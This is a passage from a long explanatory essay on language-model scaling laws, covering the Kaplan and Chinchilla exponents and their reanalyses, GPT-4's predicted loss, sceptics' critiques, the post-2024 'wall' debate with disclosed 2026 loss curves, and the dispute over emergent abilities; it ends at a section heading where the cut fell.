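The comparison had flaws. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a better version of the training algorithm and stored its parameters at higher precision, both of which lower the loss. Chinchilla's training text was four times as large, so it was also more likely to include some of the test material. And DeepMind had only two models to compare at that scale. But the smaller test at 10^21 FLOP avoided the mismatch in training methods and supported the same conclusion.

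The new recipe was also uncertain when extrapolated to much larger models. For a model with a trillion parameters, the three methods gave estimates of about 21, 27 and 94 trillion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their data, which suggested that the best models at large compute budgets might be even smaller.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run. Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 recipe accounts for the cost of running the model.

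### Why the 2020 exponent was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule in every run, lowering the learning rate to zero over about 130 billion tokens. If they measured a model's loss after 10 billion tokens, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been on a schedule designed to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they were.

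Two reanalyses in 2024 found other causes. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), looked at the embeddings, which Kaplan's team had left out of its parameter counts and Hoffmann's team had included. Pearce and Song estimate the full count as

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. The smallest model in the 2020 paper, with N = 768, really had about 436,000 parameters. At about 10 million, embeddings are half the total, and at 1.5 billion they are under 4%.

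This distorts the slope because, among very small models, a thousandfold increase in N raises the real size only about tenfold. Replacing size in Hoffmann's formula with N^(1/3), and leaving embeddings out of the compute as well, gives an exponent of about 0.72 for the smallest models. The exponent approaches 0.46 only for large ones. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training 20 models across the 2020 range of sizes, counted size and compute Kaplan's way, and got an exponent close to 0.73. So a researcher counting this way could get the wrong exponent even if Hoffmann's formula were exactly right.

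Porian and colleagues retrained the models instead, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first copied the 2020 set-up and got an exponent close to 0.88, which was Kaplan's figure before his correction for batch size. Then they fixed one problem at a time:

1. Counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, brought the exponent down to 0.70.
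2. Shortening the warmup brought it to 0.60. Kaplan's team had raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens of every run. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so it would have finished training before its warmup was over.
3. Tuning the training settings for each size of model brought it to 0.52.

The last of these experiments didn't lower the learning rate at the end of training. Porian and colleagues recovered almost the whole correction without fixing the schedule, though a mismatched schedule may still have harmed the 2020 runs. Hoffmann's group had found the right exponent but apparently put too much weight on the schedule as a reason for the earlier error.

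The two reanalyses weigh the causes of the error differently, but both trace it mostly to small models. Embeddings, the last layer and the warmup make a large difference in a tiny network and very little in a huge one. Because these effects changed steadily with size, they altered the slope of the line but left it looking straight. Kaplan's team measured a trend that was real for their models under their counting method, then applied it to models a hundred times larger.

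Hoffmann's numbers also needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), recovered 240 data points from one of Hoffmann's plots and refitted the formula. Their best estimate of the constant in the numerator of the data term was about 2,085, compared with Hoffmann's 410.7, but its standard error was about 1,290, so the data constrain it only weakly. Rounding Hoffmann's data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the predicted loss for Chinchilla by about 0.02, nearly half its predicted advantage over Gopher.

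Besiroglu and colleagues also thought that Hoffmann's team had reported far too narrow a range for the exponent from their third method, just 0.454 to 0.455. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked this with a more exact reading of the plot and found a range over forty times wider. Researchers estimate such a range by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data. The false precision reappeared when each refit started from the original fitted values, a common shortcut. The corrected central estimate was about 0.50, closer than the published 0.46 to the results of Hoffmann's other two methods.

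The trend in loss held through all this, but laboratories had allocated very large budgets using a number derived from it that turned out to be wrong. That number, an exponent of 0.73, depended on how the team counted parameters and tuned small networks, although it looks like a physical constant. Amodei, who had co-written the 2020 paper, accepted the change. In September 2023 he told Midha that under "the basic logic of the scaling laws", model size and data should each grow as the square root of compute.

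### GPT-4's loss, predicted in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the most direct test of the loss trend. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company predicted the model's final loss without using any partial results. It fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, a power law in compute with a floor, to much smaller models. The report's wording is ambiguous about their size, but none used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the largest in the loss fit may have used only a ten-thousandth. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss matched the prediction almost exactly.

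OpenAI wanted this because a run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so engineers have to use small models to judge whether it is going well.

The result is impressive but has two weaknesses. OpenAI published a graph without the constants, the size of the error or the amount of compute, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. Total loss is also easier to predict accurately than it sounds, because most of it is a floor that doesn't change with scale. In Hoffmann's formula, the floor makes up about 86% of Gopher's loss, so a forecast that got the rest wrong by 10% would miss the total by only about 1.4%.

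Even so, the evidence from this period strongly supported the claim that loss keeps falling along a fitted line. The line held from the 2020 models to GPT-3, and a similar one held up to GPT-4. Chinchilla succeeded in a direct trial, which showed that the formulas could guide model design. The pure power law had to be changed to include a minimum loss, and the best way to train a model changed too, but no laboratory reported a properly trained model that fell far off the trend.

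OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's ability to solve the small programming problems in HumanEval. A model's pass rate is the fraction of its attempts that work, and OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law in compute. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were good for all but the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

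OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method needs every model in the fit to solve every problem at least occasionally. It can therefore predict how quickly an existing ability will improve, but not when a missing one will first appear. OpenAI admitted that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse at it as they grew, and extending that trend would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but it did very well. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend partly on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option.

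The claim that lower loss brings broad new abilities was roughly right, but too vague to show which abilities would appear or when. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did as well on multiple-choice exams with only pretraining as it did after further training on human feedback, so this ability seems to come from predicting text. But OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scale and how much from better data or design.

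### What the sceptics got right

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the best-known attack on scaling of these years, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", in *Nautilus*. He argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had, and that they do not measure comprehension. He suggested that deep learning might already be near diminishing returns, and pointed to research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling seemed to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

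Hoffmann and colleagues released their paper later the same month. It bears directly on his four examples, because Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher for the same compute:

| Marcus's example | Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, no examples given | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| Common sense | Winogrande | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| Reasoning | MMLU formal logic (chance is 25%) | 35.7% | 33.3% |
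| Toxicity | Average toxicity score, lower is better | 0.081 | 0.087 |

Marcus was wrong about truthfulness and common sense, at least as these tests measure them. Some of the large models that seemed to show scaling faltering had been trained on too little text. In 2023, GPT-4 reached 87.5% on Winogrande, a common-sense test, with a few examples in its prompt. Marcus was right about toxicity, which Hoffmann and colleagues found to be largely independent of loss. His criticism of reasoning was reasonable in 2022 but weaker after GPT-4 scored 92% on grade-school maths problems, though OpenAI notes that it had included part of that test's training set in GPT-4's pretraining.

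Forecasters also underestimated progress. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed 63.4% more than a year early, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. These results count against the idea that returns were about to diminish.

Marcus replied that the basic faults remained. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts and reason unreliably, and OpenAI conceded in its report that GPT-4 "is not fully reliable" and makes both kinds of error. In March 2024 he returned to his essay and argued that the same problems were still unsolved. This fairly defends what he said about reliability, but not the suggestion that progress was about to slow. A "wall" can mean that improvement stops or that a particular fault persists. Improvement hadn't stopped, but he could still claim that faults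 persisted. His argument for adding symbols remained unsettled, since nobody had shown either that symbols were necessary or that scale alone would make models reliable.

His warning that scaling laws are only observations, similar to the one Kaplan's team gave in 2020, has proved sound. The 0.73 exponent, for example, didn't hold outside the conditions in which researchers had measured it.

### Human-level ability

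By some measures, models had passed people by 2022. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters, did better than the average human on BIG-bench, a collection of short tests. That is still a long way from doing a person's job, and GPT-4's results were extremely uneven. It scored around the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, but below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. On the AMC 10, a maths contest for younger high-school students, it got 30 points out of 150, which is less than the 37.5 points a blank answer sheet earns under the contest's partial credit for unanswered questions.

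In 2023 Patel told Amodei that someone who had heard in 2018 what the models of 2023 could do would have assumed they had human-level intelligence, but that they clearly didn't. Amodei answered that this was an area where "I was not prescient and I was surprised as well". He had once imagined intelligence as a single scale on which the village idiot and Einstein sit very close together, so that a model would cross the human range quickly. Instead, models reached human level at different times for different tasks, and the range of human skill turned out to be wide.

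He had also misjudged what to do after GPT-3. In 2020 he thought it had captured the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding RL would now be more efficient than training larger models. He expected scaling to keep working but doubted that it was the best path. Although he was one of scaling's leading advocates, he had underestimated how much pretraining would continue to improve models.

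The GPT-3 paper, which Amodei and Kaplan co-wrote, warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", because the loss gives every token equal weight and a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world. It suggested that models could also learn goals from people, use reinforcement learning or train on images. OpenAI used human feedback and images in GPT-4, so it wasn't a test of text prediction alone.

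The period from 2019 to 2023 therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that enough scale brings human-level ability. The models improved quickly enough to make the claim more believable than in 2019, but none had general human-level ability. None of the formulas gave the compute at which a model should reach it, so any shortfall could be blamed on the model being too small.

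## Have the returns to pretraining fallen since 2024?

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest new language models had disappointed the companies training them, and commentators began to write that scaling had "hit a wall". People have used the phrase for at least four claims:

- The scaling law broke, so that a larger and properly trained model no longer reached the loss that the formula predicted.
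- The law held, but each further step down in loss became too expensive.
- Developers ran short of text to train on.
- Loss kept falling, but lower loss stopped making models more useful.

A disappointing model is consistent with any of them. To tell them apart, outsiders need a model's loss, compute and abilities, but for most of the dispute they could observe only its abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic released some of their loss figures in late 2026.

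"Returns" is ambiguous too. It can mean the gain from adding compute while the training method stays the same, which the 2020 law describes. It can also mean the yearly gain from everything a laboratory does to improve pretraining, including better methods. The evidence since 2024 looks quite different for each meaning.

### From Orion to an "age of research"

The Information reported on 9 November 2024 that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees who tried it found it better with language but not reliably better at coding. Four days later, Bloomberg's sources described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. They said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's hopes, and that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and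 cost seemed to warrant. These accounts came from unnamed people and included no loss figures.

The labs' releases fitted the reports. In December, Timothy B. Lee wrote in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published in Understanding AI, that for a year the leading labs had released small models with surprisingly strong performance, but no bigger models that were dramatically better. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year. It released the smaller model, Haiku, but never released Opus. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had kept Opus in-house and used it to produce training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025, Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved in training Sonnet, but he didn't explain what had happened to Opus.

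Sutskever was the most surprising doubter, since he had been among the first to bet on scaling. By then he had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and he gave his reasons the next month in a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He said that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He concluded that pretraining as people knew it would end. His argument is about the supply of text, so it would hold even if the scaling law were exactly right.

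A year later, Sutskever's worry had moved from the supply of text to whether good test scores meant useful ability. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do. Models scored very well on tests, he said, but one asked to fix a bug might introduce a second, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He thought models generalised far worse than people.

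The leaders quoted here mostly responded with confidence, and none of them published a loss curve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". In the same week as the press reports, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a shortage of data was one possible obstacle and that nothing was guaranteed, but that he thought scaling would probably continue because he had often seen it get past predicted obstacles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more cautious and said that the low-hanging fruit was gone. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, credited better pretraining for part of the jump from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, a jump he called as big as any the team had seen.

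### What GPT-4.5 bought

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI's own tests showed broad gains over GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a maths contest for strong high-school students, it scored 36.7%, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

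But o3-mini, a small model OpenAI had trained with RL to reason at length, scored 87.3% on the same contest. GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run, and developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Altman had warned that it was "a giant, expensive model" that wouldn't crush benchmarks, and OpenAI removed it from its API that July.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which broke the pattern of each new GPT using far more than the one before. Their explanation was that an extra dollar improved the model more when spent on RL than on pretraining. To use invented numbers, suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on RL. Multiplying the RL by ten costs another $9 million, while multiplying the pretraining by ten costs another $900 million and takes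 much longer. Even if a tenfold increase in pretraining were as useful as before, the laboratory would turn to RL. Epoch AI's researchers expected this advantage to disappear as spending on RL caught up, after which total training compute would grow again.

GPT-5 is weak evidence that the returns to pretraining had fallen, because OpenAI had found a method with higher returns. A company in that position would stop enlarging its models even if doing so still worked.

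### Are the exponents too small?

In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), Coveney and Succi ask whether scaling could make a language model reliable enough for science, where researchers need to know how uncertain a prediction is and be able to reduce that uncertainty.

If an error falls as resources to the power −α, cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random samples, α is 1/2, so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many samples. Physicists already consider that slow. With α = 0.1, about the size of the exponents for language models, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^10 times the resources, and with the 2020 compute exponent of 0.050 it takes 10^20 times.

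Coveney and Succi also suggest a cause. A neural network can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs in which extreme values are much more common. They think this is part of what lets the network learn complicated patterns, but that it also lets large errors pile up. They also cite the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo, who showed that the number of meaningless correlations in a dataset grows rapidly with its size.

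The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the exponent. The figure of 0.050 comes from a scaling law with no floor on the loss. Hoffmann's formula has a floor, and the loss above it falls roughly as compute to the power −0.155 when developers split compute well between model size and text. Cutting that part of the loss to a tenth takes about three million times the compute. That is still out of reach for any laboratory, so Coveney and Succi are right that enlarging today's models and changing nothing else won't make them scientifically reliable.

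Loss is also a poor measure of how often a model answers incorrectly. When asked for the capital of France, a model might start with "Paris" or "The capital is". Either can begin a correct answer, but the model's uncertainty about which to use increases its loss. Much of the loss on ordinary text comes from choices like this. Developers can also reduce wrong answers without changing the loss. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. Three attempts reduce the failure rate from 30% to about 3%, a tenfold cut for three times the computing. This works for proofs and code, but not for predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run, so their objection still mostly holds for such predictions.

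In *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts the trend but objects to its cost, which could rise until nobody will pay for the next step. Elsewhere he has argued that the shift to models that reason at length changes who pays and when. A company can spread the cost of pretraining over all its users, so a $100 million run adds ten cents to each of a billion queries. Longer reasoning adds a cost to every query, and that cost per query doesn't fall as more people use the model.

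One answer to Ord is that the price of reaching a given loss falls as chips and training methods improve. Another is that the value of an improvement can grow faster than its cost, as Amodei would say Anthropic's revenue shows. Ord himself considers a way to partly reduce the cost of reasoning, which is to train the next model to give directly the answers that the last one reached by long reasoning. Until late 2026, outsiders had almost no figures to check how far such savings go.

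### The loss curves of late 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Pachocki disclosed the pretraining loss (which he calls log-perplexity) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures it on code from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, and to 47% for a model with a loss of 0.76.

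Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that such a limit would miss the gains from RL, that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, and that the limit would push them towards heavier RL, which he considers riskier.

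The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that there was little difference between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. In one fit, which Cotra and Denain (2026) published for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, it has since fallen about seven times faster than before. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 by November, and a model that OpenAI hadn't released was at 0.732.

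The plot shows loss against release date, not compute, and leaves out what each model cost, so the flat stretch isn't enough to show that pretraining stalled until someone found a way to restart progress. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4, but the input price had dropped from $30 per million tokens to $2.50 by late 2024. Price is an imperfect guide to cost, but a fall that large suggests that OpenAI was using better methods to make GPT-4's level of prediction much cheaper. If a lab did this every year, its loss would stay flat even as its methods improved.

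The shape may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz attributes this worry to Ord and doubts it himself, but notes that OpenAI's held-out sample is small. A small sample affects the shape less than it might seem to, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually hard file raises all their losses together. A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could matter more, and OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 4% fewer tokens (an invented figure), each token would hold more text and be harder to predict, so the loss of a model of unchanged ability would rise from 0.91 to about 0.95. That rise is several times the recorded difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the switch would have hidden real progress after 2023, but it could not explain the steep fall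 in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

The choice of text could explain some of the steep fall. OpenAI measured loss on code, and if a laboratory adds a lot of code to its training text, its models' predictions of code will improve faster than their predictions of other text. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. He attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the work.

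Anthropic's figures offer a partial check on OpenAI's plot, since Anthropic measured its loss on different text. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, reached 0.237. An internal model from November reached 0.225. The loss fell by 11% in the first 23 months and by 19% in the next 21. Depending on the starting date and whether unreleased models are included, Anthropic's loss has been falling between one and a half and three times as fast as in its early years. This supports a real acceleration in 2026, but a much milder one than OpenAI's plot suggests.

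Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Some text is more predictable than other text, and the choice of unit can change the number a great deal. If a token averages four characters, a model with a loss of 0.8 per token has a loss of 0.2 per character. The gap between 0.225 and 0.732 therefore doesn't show which company has the better model. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

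GPT-4.5 allows a rough test of whether the scaling law stopped holding. 机器之心 gives its loss as 0.876, about 4% below GPT-4's, for roughly ten times the compute. The 2020 law predicted a fall of 11%. Hoffmann's formula, which includes a floor, predicts only about 2%, if one starts from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The comparison is crude because both formulas describe loss on web text, while these losses are on code. The tokenizer may also have changed, and some of the fall must have come from two years of better methods. Still, GPT-4.5's loss is about what someone who believed in a floor would have expected, and it was disappointing only to people who had extrapolated the 2020 law's straight line.

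There is thus no good evidence that the law stopped holding, but there is some evidence that its simplest form was too optimistic. Properly confirming the law would require a laboratory to publish the compute and loss of several large models it trained by the same method, and neither company has done so.

### Was the next step too expensive?

Kaplan also said in his reply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. McCandlish said the same on the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses only about five times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which was trained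 in 2022.

Anthropic's models had for some time been smaller than people assumed. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a note in which the business professor Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The company added that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but most of those released the next year still didn't reach 10^26 FLOP.

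Extra compute alone probably can't account for the fall in Anthropic's loss. The loss fell by 15% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. By the 2020 exponent, that would take about 26 times the compute, and more if the loss has a floor. If Fable 5.2 stayed under 10^26 FLOP, 3.7 Sonnet would have used less than 4 × 10^24, which is hard to reconcile with its cost of tens of millions of dollars. McCandlish's statement covers only most of the year's models, so Fable 5.2 could be an exception. Otherwise, much of the fall came from better data or methods.

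The claim that the next step had become too expensive was therefore roughly right about GPT-4.5. OpenAI paid for ten times the compute, got a modest fall in loss, and soon withdrew the model from developers. The claim was wrong as a forecast that pretraining would stop improving, because laboratories found cheaper ways to lower the loss. Returns to compute with a fixed training method are about as poor as they always were, but returns to pretraining research seem to have risen.

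This is awkward for both camps. Sceptics who expected small exponents to halt progress had assumed that developers would stay on the same trend line. Amodei's memo had played down clever new techniques, but two researchers who co-wrote the original scaling laws now say that algorithms account for much of the progress. According to 机器之心, Kaplan even thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

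A defender of the memo could reasonably reply that if a laboratory needs thousands of experiments to find a better method, its total compute may still predict its progress even when the size of its final run does not. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all consume large amounts of it. But a relationship between total compute and progress would be a different law from the one Kaplan and McCandlish measured in 2020, and nobody has published a fit for it.

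### Did text run short?

Sutskever's point about the internet is hard to dispute in the long run. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. By Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. Using all 300 trillion would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much compute.

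Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training it on fresh text. But many companies train small models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, which uses up text faster.

The world had not run out of text in 2024, though good text on difficult subjects is much scarcer than text in general. In a recorded conversation with Altman in April 2025, members of the OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5 said that data was becoming the bottleneck because compute was growing much faster than the supply of text. They hoped for algorithms that learn more from the same amount of text.

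Something like that may have happened, given that loss fell sharply the following year. Neither company has disclosed how much text it used, how much of that text was generated by other models, or how many times it trained a model on each page. The shortage of text probably put pressure on laboratories and was one reason for their interest in new methods, but pretraining kept improving through at least 2026.

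### Did lower loss stop bringing ability?

Kaplan compared loss with ability using AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Like the public index, AECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, but it also includes hundreds of Anthropic's own tests. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch AI*, few results link these internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as the public can use them. This favours Claude, so comparisons between models from the same company are safer.

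机器之心 reports these figures, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives matching ones for the models up to 2025. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for an updated version of 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's scale) | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
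| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan mainly argues that ability can rise a lot while loss stays the same. The three Claude Sonnets have the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scored about ten points above the first. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a rule based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Pachocki agrees that loss doesn't capture this kind of progress, and lists this among the drawbacks of his measure.

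The table also contains evidence against the view that lower loss had stopped improving ability by 2025. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o uses the long reasoning that OpenAI introduced with o1. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher, though newer data and better post-training may explain some of the difference. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and OpenAI could later run it for much less than GPT-4.5.

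From Fable 5 to the November internal model, Anthropic's loss fell by 10% and the score rose by 16 points. Lower loss almost always went with a higher score, but an internal model from August scored slightly lower than Opus 5.5, released in September, despite having a lower loss (0.238 against 0.243). RL presumably also improved from one model to the next, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the gain came from pretraining.

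The same difficulty affects Pachocki's best example. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and he writes that groundbreaking results began when the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but asks how much of the gain came from the lower loss, since everything else about the models was improving too. To find out, OpenAI could apply the same RL to two base models with different losses and compare their results on the problems.

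Scores on the public capability index began rising faster while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change came roughly when reasoning models arrived and laboratories turned to RL. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the company's scores. Neither result would be expected if capability depended on loss alone.

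By the available measures, lower loss has therefore continued to make models more capable, but it is no longer the main difference between one model and the next. Kaplan still considers it useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is much less useful for predicting the quality of the product that a company eventually sells. In 2025 Sutskever asked why models that do so well on tests make mistakes that a competent person would not. None of this evidence resolves his complaint, because an index built from benchmarks measures the success on tests that he already granted.

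## Can capability be extrapolated as loss can?

In 2023 Patel asked Amodei whether he could predict the loss at which a particular ability would appear. Amodei said this was much harder than predicting the loss itself. He compared the loss to average weather, which forecasters can predict, and a single ability to the weather on a particular day, which they mostly can't. When he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he didn't know when the models would learn arithmetic or programming, and sometimes an ability appeared very abruptly.

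The comparison is good because the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.5. The model has gone from hopeless to fairly good at arithmetic, but its average loss has dropped by only 0.00025. That is far smaller than the random variation between runs in the 2020 experiments, so nobody would notice the improvement from the loss curve.

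### The argument over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped.

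Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. A common rule gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens, and p is the typical chance of getting each one right given the ones before it, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^10 = e^(−10 × loss per token)

The table shows what happens if the loss on these answers halves with every tenfold increase in compute (the numbers are invented):

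| Compute | Loss per answer token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss falls along a perfect power law. But on a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly around the third row.

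Schaeffer's group showed this effect in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of giving credit only for perfect answers, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they also found that small models got some sums completely right. By choosing a strict scoring rule, they produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any.

Amodei told Patel about a similar pattern the same year. A model's chance of giving the right sum might climb from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, long before it got the sum right. He thought some continuous process was going on but said he didn't understand it at all.

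This argument makes abilities less mysterious, but it doesn't make them easy to forecast. To use the smooth curve, a forecaster needs the loss on that task's answers, which the model's overall loss doesn't provide. Someone who needs a correct sum also cares about the last column, even if its shape is misleading. Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite later work in which certain breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

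### How many tasks follow a line?

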